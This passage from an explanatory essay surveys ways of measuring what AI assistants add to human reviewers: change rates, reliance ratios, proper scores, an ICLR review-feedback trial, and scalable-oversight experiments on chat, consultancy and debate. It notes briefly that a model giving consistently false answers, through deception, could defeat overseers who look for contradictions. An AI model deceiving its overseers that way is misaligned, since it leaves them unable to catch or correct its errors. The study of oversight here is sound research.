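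Nugget scores can also measure how much an assistant repeats human concerns. Yang and colleagues used 1,962 such concerns as nuggets and found that three AI coding tools recovered only 1.3% to 3.9% of them. This shows that the tools were poor substitutes for the human reviewers, but not how much they would have added, because a review that repeats almost no human concerns could contain many useful new points or none.

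### Why not just ask the reviewer?

It would be much easier to ask people whether an assistant told them anything new. The AAAI-26 conference survey did this in several ways, and each question's wording set a different standard for novelty. Biswas and colleagues asked paper authors whether the AI review raised important points "that the human-written reviews omitted". 34.4% agreed, 37.6% disagreed, and the remaining 28% were neutral. This question compares the AI review with a real panel's reviews, which the authors could read.

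Respondents also rated whether a review raised points that they "had not previously considered", which they could judge from their own knowledge. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored 0.61 higher than human ones. Nearly half of the committee members surveyed believed the AI had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% believed it had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught. To judge either, they had to imagine what another reviewer would have done.

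The answers cannot give a novelty rate, because each one covers a whole review. An author could agree that the AI review raised important new points whether it raised two or twenty.

Answers to questions about what people already knew are also subject to hindsight bias. Once people learn something, they tend to overestimate how much of it they knew before. Blank et al. describe an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) in which people predicted the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later remembered their predictions as more accurate than they had been.

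The same thing happens with facts. In a 1977 study by Fischhoff that Blank et al. also describe, participants learned that the story of Aladdin came from Persia, not China. They then remembered being more confident in this answer than they had been when first choosing between the two. Arnold (2005), in *I Knew That Answer Before You Told Me... Didn't I?*, calls this the knew-it-all-along effect.

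People who are warned to leave out what they have just learned still include some of it. In *The Illusory-Knowledge Effect*, Begg, Robertson and colleagues (1996) had people study factual statements and then take a general knowledge test. The researchers told some participants to write only the answers they would have remembered without studying, but these participants still wrote about 20% too many.

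If the reviewer in the example claimed to have already noticed a fifth of the new flaws that C reports, C's novelty rate would appear to be 40% instead of 50%. The bias could be much larger or smaller in practice, because these experiments used trivia and news events. People may remember more clearly whether they found a bug, since finding one takes effort, but a bug can also seem obvious once someone has pointed it out.

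To avoid relying on memory, the reviewer lists every problem and doubt, with a rough level of confidence, and the software saves the list before showing the assistant's output. Someone else then compares the list with the assistant's points, so the reviewer can't reinterpret a vague note to match one of them. Fichtl and colleagues also recommend that reviewers form their own assessment before reading AI feedback, though their reason is to stop the AI from anchoring the reviewer's judgement. The list will still omit whatever the reviewer knows but doesn't write down.

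Some companies will want reviewers to see the assistant's critique from the start. They could still have reviewers write notes before seeing the critique on a random sample of outputs, or have other reviewers examine the same outputs without the assistant. Using other reviewers leaves the normal review unchanged, but it measures what is new to them, and they may notice different things from the person using the assistant.

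## Counting how often the assistant changes a decision

A company that saves reviewers' verdicts before showing them the assistant's output can also count how many verdicts they change:

change rate = decisions that differ after the assistant's input / all decisions

In the example, the reviewer changes 6 of 200 verdicts with R (3%) and 26 with C (13%). The company can calculate this without knowing the right answers, but the rate for C would be the same if all 26 changes had been mistakes. With an answer key, the company can split the changes:

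change in accuracy = share changed for the better − share changed for the worse

For R, this is 2% − 1%, or 1 point. For C, it is 10% − 3%, or 7 points. These are the realised benefits calculated earlier.

Accuracy can't rise or fall by more than the share of verdicts that changed. So even without an answer key, we know that R raised or lowered this reviewer's accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

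### When the reviewer and the assistant disagree

Many researchers look only at cases where the person and the AI first gave different answers. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the switch fraction as

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the AI / decisions that first disagreed with it

If we treat the assistant not flagging an output as a verdict of "sound", the reviewer disagrees with R on 12 outputs and switches on 6 of them (50%). The reviewer disagrees with C on 60 outputs and switches on 26 of them (43%). R therefore has the higher switch fraction, although C changes more than four times as many verdicts.

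Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also consider who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to a correct AI answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

| Reviewer's first verdict | Assistant | Final verdict | With R | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
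| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 6 |

Relative AI reliance is 67% with both assistants, and relative self-reliance is 67% with R and 80% with C. These ratios measure how well the reviewer handles disagreements, but not how many there are. A company should report the counts as well, because C gives the reviewer five times as many chances to correct a mistake as R does, and relative AI reliance doesn't reflect this.

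Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the AI agrees with the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether a person who never changed their answer relied on the AI or on themselves. Including these cases can make an assistant look much more misleading than it is. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 10 used an older approach, which counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever the AI was wrong too. R misses 40 flaws, and the reviewer's final verdict is wrong on 36 of them, so by that measure over-reliance would be 90%. But the reviewer had already missed 34 of those 36 alone, so R led the reviewer to change a correct verdict to a wrong one only twice.

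People usually can't achieve perfect scores on both ratios, because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could recognise. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses a fairer benchmark, the best performance anyone could achieve by combining the person's own predictions with the AI's recommendations.

### Changing answers without judging the advice

People can change their answers without learning anything. They may follow an AI because it sounds confident, because its answer anchors theirs, or because they would have to justify disagreeing with it. Long critiques may make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

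Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows how to look for this. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise their answers. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on half of the fake ones and half of the genuine ones. For these reviews, its verdict alone therefore gave no information about whether a review was fake.

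| | AI verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong and they were right | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | −1.6 | +2.5 |

People in the first group were probably reluctant to change their answers, since they rejected correct advice (70.4%) almost as often as wrong advice (71.9%). Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high self-reliance in this group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems mistaken. The highlights, which marked the words that most influenced the AI, may have helped people tell good advice from bad. The evidence is modest, since the rise in relative AI reliance had a p-value of 0.05.

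In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people follow AI advice more often, and the increase did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. A combined measure of appropriate reliance still rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This can happen when an AI is usually right, because following it more often improves accuracy even if people don't assess the advice. But people who follow it indiscriminately can't do better than the AI alone (the deference baseline).

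### Numerical estimates

When people give a number, such as a quality score, researchers often measure how far they move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a reviewer scores an answer 60 out of 100, the assistant suggests 80, and the reviewer settles on 66, the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

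*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants in total. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. A company could probably raise its assistant's weight of advice just by introducing it as an expert.

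A higher weight is not always better. Someone with two independent and equally accurate estimates should usually average them, giving each a weight of 0.5. But if the assistant's estimate is based entirely on evidence the reviewer has already used, the right weight is 0. In the X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions without becoming significantly more accurate on average.

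Averages can also hide how people use advice. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed over 100,000 judgments from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people more often kept their first estimate unchanged. People adopted the advice completely in relatively few cases. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it in full, including any errors, and the rest ignored it.

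Weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the reviewer's first estimate, because the denominator is zero. So the measure leaves out the cases where the assistant confirms what the reviewer already thinks.

### Measuring changes in confidence

Confirming a reviewer's verdict can add information. A reviewer who is 60% sure that an output is flawed may become 95% sure after reading a critique, without changing the verdict. To measure this, the company needs to record the reviewer's probability before and after the assistant's input. One experiment in the next section records beliefs at three points.

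If p₀ is the first probability and p₁ the second, the change in log-odds is

ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)]

For someone who combines evidence correctly, the change in log odds equals the strength of the new evidence. Moving from 50% to 90% is a change of 2.2, and moving from 90% to 99% is a change of 2.4. The second move therefore takes slightly stronger evidence, although it is much smaller in percentage points and would rarely alter a verdict. Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so the company might limit reports to between 1% and 99%.

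A persuasive but false critique can also cause a large change in log-odds. A proper score accounts for this by comparing the probability with the truth, and is designed so that people score best on average by reporting what they really believe. Squared error and log loss are both proper scores. With y equal to 1 for a flawed output and 0 for a sound one, the improvements are:

improvement in squared error = (p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

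improvement in log loss = log₂(q₁/q₀)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities the reviewer gave to the true state before and after the critique. For the reviewer who went from 60% to 95% confident that a flawed output was flawed, squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.0025 and log loss falls by 0.66 bits. If the critique was wrong and the output was sound, both scores get worse.

The average improvement in log loss is the realised benefit in bits, so the company can compare it with the added information, v(A|H). In the example, C adds 0.362 bits per output if the reviewer uses it perfectly. About a quarter of this comes from the 110 outputs that neither the reviewer nor C flagged. The reviewer should become more confident that each of these is sound, but wouldn't change any of those verdicts.

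### Does information matter if it changes no action?

Extra confidence is worthless if the reviewer can only accept or reject outputs and nobody uses the reviewer's confidence later. By the definition of added information, a signal that can never change the best verdict adds nothing when we measure value by accuracy.

But overseers can usually do more than accept or reject. Suppose the company can send any output for a second review, which always finds any flaw and costs 0.15 times as much as a missed flaw. When the reviewer works alone, each of the 140 unflagged outputs has a 29% chance of being flawed, so the company should send them all, which costs as much as 21 missed flaws.

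If the reviewer uses C perfectly, they flag 30 more outputs, and each of the other 110 has only a 9% chance of being flawed. Passing those 110 now results in a lower loss, even though it misses 10 flaws. The total loss falls from 21 to 10. Of that reduction of 11, 6.5 comes from outputs on which the reviewer's verdict did not change.

The reply is therefore right that information must be able to change an action, but changes in verdicts are only some of the changes that matter. Information that changes nothing today may also change a decision once more evidence arrives, as in the rare-disease case, where treatment was justified only by the two flags together.

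Squared error is also a sensible measure for a company that doesn't yet know how it will use reviewers' judgments or how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose rejecting a sound output causes a loss of c, passing a flawed one causes a loss of 1 − c, and the company chooses the option with the lower expected loss given the reviewer's stated probability. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the expected loss is exactly half the squared error of that probability.

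### A trial with 45,000 conference reviews

People also revise their work without help, so a change rate needs a control group. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the ICLR 2025 conference, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). They built an AI agent that read each selected review alongside the paper and privately sent the reviewer suggestions about an hour after the review came in. Reviewers could revise their reviews or ignore the suggestions.

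Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback (26.6%) and 2,103 of the 22,364 in the control group (9.4%). Without the control group, the organisers might have credited the agent with updates that reviewers would have made anyway.

The 26.6% covers only reviews that received feedback. The researchers assigned 22,467 reviews to receive it, but 3,521 got none, because the agent classified 2,692 as already well written and its feedback on the other 829 failed automatic quality checks. Leaving these out makes the comparison with the control group less fair, because that group still includes its well-written reviews, whose writers may revise at a different rate.

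The update rate for everyone assigned to feedback would be 22.4% if reviewers updated none of the 3,521 reviews, and 23.9% if they updated them as often as the controls did. Being assigned to feedback therefore raised the update rate by at least 13 percentage points, and probably by about 14 or 15. Subtracting 9.4% from 26.6% would give 17.

These updates are weak evidence that reviewers learned anything about the papers, because Thakkar and colleagues did not design the agent to suggest new ideas. It mostly asked reviewers to make vague comments more specific. One reviewer had criticised a paper for its limited focus on visual tasks other than classification. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added them almost word for word. This made the review more useful to the authors but did not change its criticism.

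The agent could also point out parts of a paper that a reviewer had overlooked. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. Such feedback gave the reviewer new information, but it was rare because the agent had to support it with a direct quotation from the paper.

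During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the controls, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, also not a significant difference. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say these results fit the agent's purpose, which was to improve discussion and not to argue for or against papers.

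The agent had a large effect on the text of reviews and almost none on the scores, so the change rate in this trial depends on what counts as a decision. The new text was probably better, since two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. But the sample included only reviews whose writers had followed most of the suggestions.

### What the conference reviewers said

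In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 reviewers who had received the agent's feedback and interviewed nine of them. Of those surveyed, 78.4% had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% had revised them. That revision rate is about twice the rate in the trial, probably because reviewers who volunteer for a survey about reviewing tend to be more engaged.

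Of the 19 people who described their revisions, nine added explanations or examples and six made their wording clearer. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Several of those who made no changes called the suggestions generic or redundant. An interviewee who added a few sentences still said of the feedback, "I don't think it's very useful".

In the AAAI-26 survey described earlier, many people found AI reviews useful but few changed their evaluations. Here, some people changed their reviews without finding the feedback useful. A company therefore can't safely use reported usefulness to estimate how often decisions change, or the reverse.

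More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. They may have already known what the agent told them, or they may have been too confident to listen. The change rate is low in both cases, so the company would need the reviewers' earlier notes or an answer key to tell which is right.

### Changed diagnoses and changed treatments

Doctors face a similar problem when they evaluate a medical test. Researchers can ask doctors to write down a diagnosis and a treatment plan before seeing the result, then count how often the doctors change each one. It is important to count these changes separately because a scan might reveal a different disease that calls for the same treatment. A scan might also lead to a new treatment that turns out to be worse for the patient.

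A test can also be valuable without changing either. If a surgeon plans to remove a tumour and a scan shows that it hasn't spread, the operation goes ahead, but the surgeon now has a much better reason to perform it.

This method can also exaggerate a test's influence. A doctor who knows a scan result is coming may put little thought into the first plan, since nobody will act on it. Reviewers could do the same if they know they will see the assistant's output a minute later. The company can discourage this by sometimes treating the first verdict as final, without telling reviewers in advance when it will do so.

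### How often programmers act on AI comments

Software companies have many records of code changes made after AI feedback, because programmers routinely review each other's code before adding it to a project, and AI tools now comment on it too. Reports differ widely on how often programmers act on these comments.

| Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | AI comments resolved by later code changes | About 40% |
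| One company, 2024 | AI comments accepted and implemented | 73.8% |
| 300 open-source projects, 2026 | AI code suggestions adopted | 16.6% |
| The same 300 projects | Human code suggestions adopted | 56.5% |

The Google estimate comes from *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024), and the 73.8% from *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024). The most recent figures come from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), in which Zhong, Noei and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations. The studies covered different tools and programmers and counted different things, so these rates don't show that AI comments became less useful between 2024 and 2026.

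The gap between human and AI suggestions within the same projects is more informative, but it doesn't measure novelty either. A programmer may follow a colleague's suggestion because the colleague can refuse to approve the code. Programmers may also ignore an AI comment that is correct and new to them if the problem is too small to be worth fixing.

Adopting a suggestion doesn't always improve the code. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of code more than adopted suggestions from humans did. Comments also take time to deal with. At the company with the 73.8% acceptance rate, the average time to close a proposed change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced the AI reviewer, although it fell by about half on one project.

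A comment may even be recorded as resolved when the programmer hasn't fixed the problem. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a program that should reject quantities of zero or less but accepts −3. Reformatting the code can make a reviewer's comment about this look outdated while the program still accepts −3. A later fix might reject negative numbers but still accept zero.

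Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the line it refers to has changed. Of the cases where the problem remained, the rule counted 72.9% as resolved. The cases came from code histories that Alenezi created artificially to study how such errors arise, so the figure doesn't estimate how common they are in real projects.

None of the rates in the table measures how often programmers would have made the same change without the AI. At the company with the 73.8% rate, programmers made 88 sets of changes after the AI had commented but before any human reviewer had. This suggests they were responding to the AI, but without it they might still have found some of the problems themselves or fixed them after a colleague pointed them out.

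To measure how often the AI's comments change what gets fixed, a company could withhold a random sample of them until the programmer and human reviewers have finished, then check which of those problems they fixed anyway. If they fixed 74% of the problems in comments they saw and 50% of those in comments they didn't see, the AI would have raised the share fixed by 24 percentage points. The company could then show the programmer the withheld comments before releasing the code, so the experiment wouldn't leave known bugs in place.

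## Experiments where the reviewer lacks the text or the expertise

Some experiments on scalable oversight give the AI an obvious advantage over the reviewer, such as access to a long story that the reviewer has no time to read or knowledge of a specialised subject, so the AI should have a lot of information to add. The questions have known answers, so researchers can compare assisted accuracy with both the unaided baseline and the deference baseline (always accepting the AI's answer). People who beat only the unaided baseline have learned something from the AI, but their own judgment has not improved on its answers.

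### Chat help with exams and long stories

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports an early experiment of this kind, using a design called sandwiching that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system outperforms typical people but not experts, then test how well non-experts can do it with help from the AI but not from experts. In this experiment, answer keys took the place of experts.

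Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU consists mostly of practice exam questions, from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. They could chat with an Anthropic model, which was given the whole story for QuALITY questions.

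| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored 18 points higher than people alone on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY. They also beat the AI's best results by about 10 points on both, so they exceeded the deference baseline.

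The experiment was small. The results cover only four participants per task, each of whom answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 without it. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task, one who had scored 84% on MMLU without help and one who had scored 89% on QuALITY without help. Excluding them makes sense in a study of people who lack the knowledge, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help.

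Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the assistant. An overseer checking new work gets no such feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since assisted accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the questions.

### How deferring can look like oversight

Participants said they had cross-examined the assistant, for example by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that this helped on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They were also less likely to be right if they had restarted the conversation. An extended version of the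 paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), also analysed a replication with a stronger model, in which the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A rough calculation shows how accurate this strategy could be. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would get about 57% right, which matches the unaided accuracy. If they instead accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, their accuracy rises to about 76%. Participants with the assistant achieved almost exactly this accuracy, and the strategy involves no checking of the model.

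The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the model does as well on questions people find hard as on the others. Conversations may also have run long only because the questions were hard, in which case the transcripts would look the same even if cross-examination helped. But the result on MMLU can't show that people were good at spotting the model's mistakes.

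The assistant did add information under this strategy, because it answered questions that people could not. But the person contributes less as the model improves, which is a problem for oversight. When the model is right 57% of the time, the participant in the calculation adds 18 points to its accuracy by correcting its errors on the 43% of questions they know. At 90%, the same knowledge adds only about 4 points, and the participant still catches none of the errors on the other questions.

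QuALITY is different because nobody could already know the answers to questions about an unfamiliar story. Conversations were about 4.5 messages long whether participants got the answer right or wrong. One useful way to check the assistant's answer was to ask for a quotation that contained it and then find the quotation in the story. When the assistant only paraphrased, participants could still search the story for a distinctive word it had used.

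The overall scores don't show how much this checking contributed. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72% if the model performs as it did when asked directly and 77% if it performs as it did with the best prompting. Participants scored 77%. The calculated figures are too high, though, because someone who spent the five minutes working out an answer alone would have had no time left to consult the assistant.

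### Chatting with a model that is right three times in four

To make deferring on this basis less useful, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two options. The 192 participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and then revised their probabilities. Before the chat, half of them also read arguments the model had written for both options.

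| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before the chat | 55% |
| People after the chat | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Chatting raised accuracy by about 14 points, so people clearly got some information from the model. But people who only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone. Had they used the model perfectly, their accuracy would have been at least 75%, so their behavioural penalty was at least 6 points.

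Each participant saw three questions that the model had answered correctly when asked directly and one it had answered wrongly. Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. But they also missed roughly 100 of the 576 it had got right, so they got fewer right overall than the model had.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome the model's error. In 20 of them, the model itself had given the right answer during the chat. In 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. These 40 are better evidence of oversight than anything in the average scores. But the method would fail if the model's false answers were consistent, whether through deception or error, because people would have no contradictions to find.

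Reading both arguments did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with chatting alone. In an unplanned analysis, it did help on the questions the model had got wrong. A second argument should help most on these questions, because without it people would have to find their own reasons to doubt the model.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

In a larger experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and a way to check the AI. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. Participants first gave a probability for each of the two options. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and gave new probabilities. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI, and gave their final probabilities. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions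 (75%).

Half the participants also received six AI-written suggestions about what to research. For a question about translating "cry" into Lojban, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of the word the AI had chosen.

Participants scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, which is not a significant difference, and neither group scored higher than the AI alone. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, in which the researchers paid a bonus for correct answers and told participants they could research for longer.

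Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI output and also scored 73%. The AI's answer and reasoning therefore seem to have added almost nothing to people's scores beyond what ordinary web search gave them. This comparison is weak because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the search-only group, and ten people are too few to rule out a benefit of several points. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, so the information needed to beat the AI was available online, although few people found it.

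The recorded probabilities show that participants became more confident in the AI's answer during their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

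A search that finds no contradiction is good evidence for an answer only if it would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. A layperson who spends 20 minutes on the law of hearsay may easily miss the relevant exception. The participants' research still had some value, since they moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

The suggestions may also have pointed people in the wrong direction. For each of the 12 questions the AI got wrong, an expert judged which suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. On average, only 39% were, and only 55% of those the AI had marked as high priority. Perhaps this is because the suggestions came from the same model that had made the mistake.

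The average log-odds of the correct answer can rise without people learning anything, because it also goes up when they become more confident in answers that are usually right. Among participants without suggestions, it rose by 1.17 over the whole process, with about two thirds of the rise coming during the research, but this rise alone doesn't show that they learned a lot. Someone who always gave a 75% probability to the AI's answer would average 0.55 on these questions, while someone who always gave it 95% would average 1.47, although neither knows anything beyond what the AI said. Log loss, a proper score, is correctly worse for the second person (1.14 bits against 0.81).

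### Debates about a story the reviewer can't read

The QuALITY stories also became a common test for debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer, each supported by short excerpts from the story. Another 194 people then had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

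This design separates the value of the arguments from the value of the evidence they cite. On about half the questions, chosen by two different criteria for having the most tempting wrong answers, people were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the excerpts and 71.7% with the excerpts and arguments. The excerpts helped, but the arguments added nothing measurable. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the people said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

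The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more encouraging results from a different set-up, which hid the story from the reviewer completely. Two debaters who could read the story argued for different answers over several rounds, and the software marked their quotations from it as genuine. The reviewer could ask questions and decided when to stop. Most of the debaters were students on New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions.

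For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the reviewer tries to find out whether that answer is right. The researchers assigned the expert the wrong answer half the time.

With human experts, reviewers were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). With GPT-4, they were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, not a detectable difference. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project and the mix of participants changed over time.

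Human debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and human consultancies 5.8%, so debate did not work by showing reviewers more of the text. A debater's claim can be informative even without a quotation, because the opponent has read the same story and would probably object if the claim were false. In human consultancies, 52% of reviewers' mistakes involved failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent has a strong incentive to present that evidence.

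In debates, GPT-4 often repeated quoted material when it could have added new information. About 35% of what it quoted had already appeared in the same debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

### The share of the knowledge gap that debate closes

Hiding the text gives researchers a natural scale for these results. At one end is the accuracy of a reviewer with no text, and at the other is the accuracy of someone who has read all of it:

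share of gap closed = (accuracy with debate − accuracy with no text) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy with no text)

The stories were fictional and each question had two options, so a reviewer without the text should be right 50% of the time. Reviewers' first probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which supports this. Michael and colleagues estimated that a perfectly informed reader would agree with the answer key only 92.5% of the time, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Reviewers were right 84% of the time after human debates, so those debates closed (84 − 50)/(92.5 − 50), or 80%, of the gap between guessing and being perfectly informed.

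| | Accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 80% |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 56% |
| AI debate | 78% | 66% |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 71% |

These shares are imprecise. With 154 human debates, the margin of error on the 80% is about 14 percentage points, even if we treat every debate as independent. The result also depends on the upper limit, because if a fully informed reader could match the answer key every time, human debate would have closed only 68% of the gap.

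The same calculation works for the chat experiment on QuALITY, where the assistant closed 63% of the gap between individuals with five minutes and readers with unlimited time. But the published figure for untimed readers comes from a team, so a fairer comparison uses the participants' combined votes. The accuracy of those votes rose from 50% to 86% with the assistant, which closed 83% of the gap. These results don't show that chat works as well as debate, because the chat participants could search the story themselves and their assistant was not trying to mislead them.

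Michael and colleagues calculated from the reviewers' probabilities that human debates conveyed an average of 0.09 bits per round, while AI debates and both kinds of consultancy conveyed 0.01 or less. Reviewers of AI debates were right 78% of the time, and would have gained 0.24 bits over a whole debate if their confidence had matched their accuracy. Instead, they gained almost nothing, probably because confident mistakes cancelled out the gains from correct answers. Reviewers in every setting were overconfident when they reported probabilities of 90% or more.

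AI debate therefore closed two thirds of the gap in accuracy and almost none of it in bits.

### Debate when the AI has no hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024. Khan and colleagues hid the text from reviewers and found that debates between AI models helped them substantially, and that more persuasive debaters improved the results. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges instead of humans and tested a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

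According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate mainly to label answers for training, found a benefit only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The definition of added information would lead us to expect this result, since debaters who know no more than the judge can contribute little except reasoning.

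More recent experiments have tested people on factual claims about the real world, about which they may already hold strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims true or false before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite relevant sources.

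Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Both groups had a chance to reconsider, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain from debate. The main difference was that debate misled fewer people. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates turned a correct judgment into a wrong one, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

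Nobody measured how well a person with all the sources would do, so the share of the gap that debate closed is uncertain. If the upper limit were 100%, debate would have closed 19% of the gap, much less than in the experiments with hidden stories. Someone who already has an opinion may discount an argument that a person with no opinion would accept.

Carro and colleagues tested people on lesser-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

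The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The debate group started well below 50%, so more than half of its improvement only brought it up to chance. Even an uninformative debate would have moved accuracy toward 50% if it made people guess again. Two other groups, which read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, started at 52.0% and 50.5% and had gained 11 and 4 points by the end of the debate. Weighted by the group sizes that the percentages imply, the three groups together rose from about 48% to 59%, so 10 points is a better estimate.

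Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Their human results support this only weakly. People who were less confident at the start gained about 4 points more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

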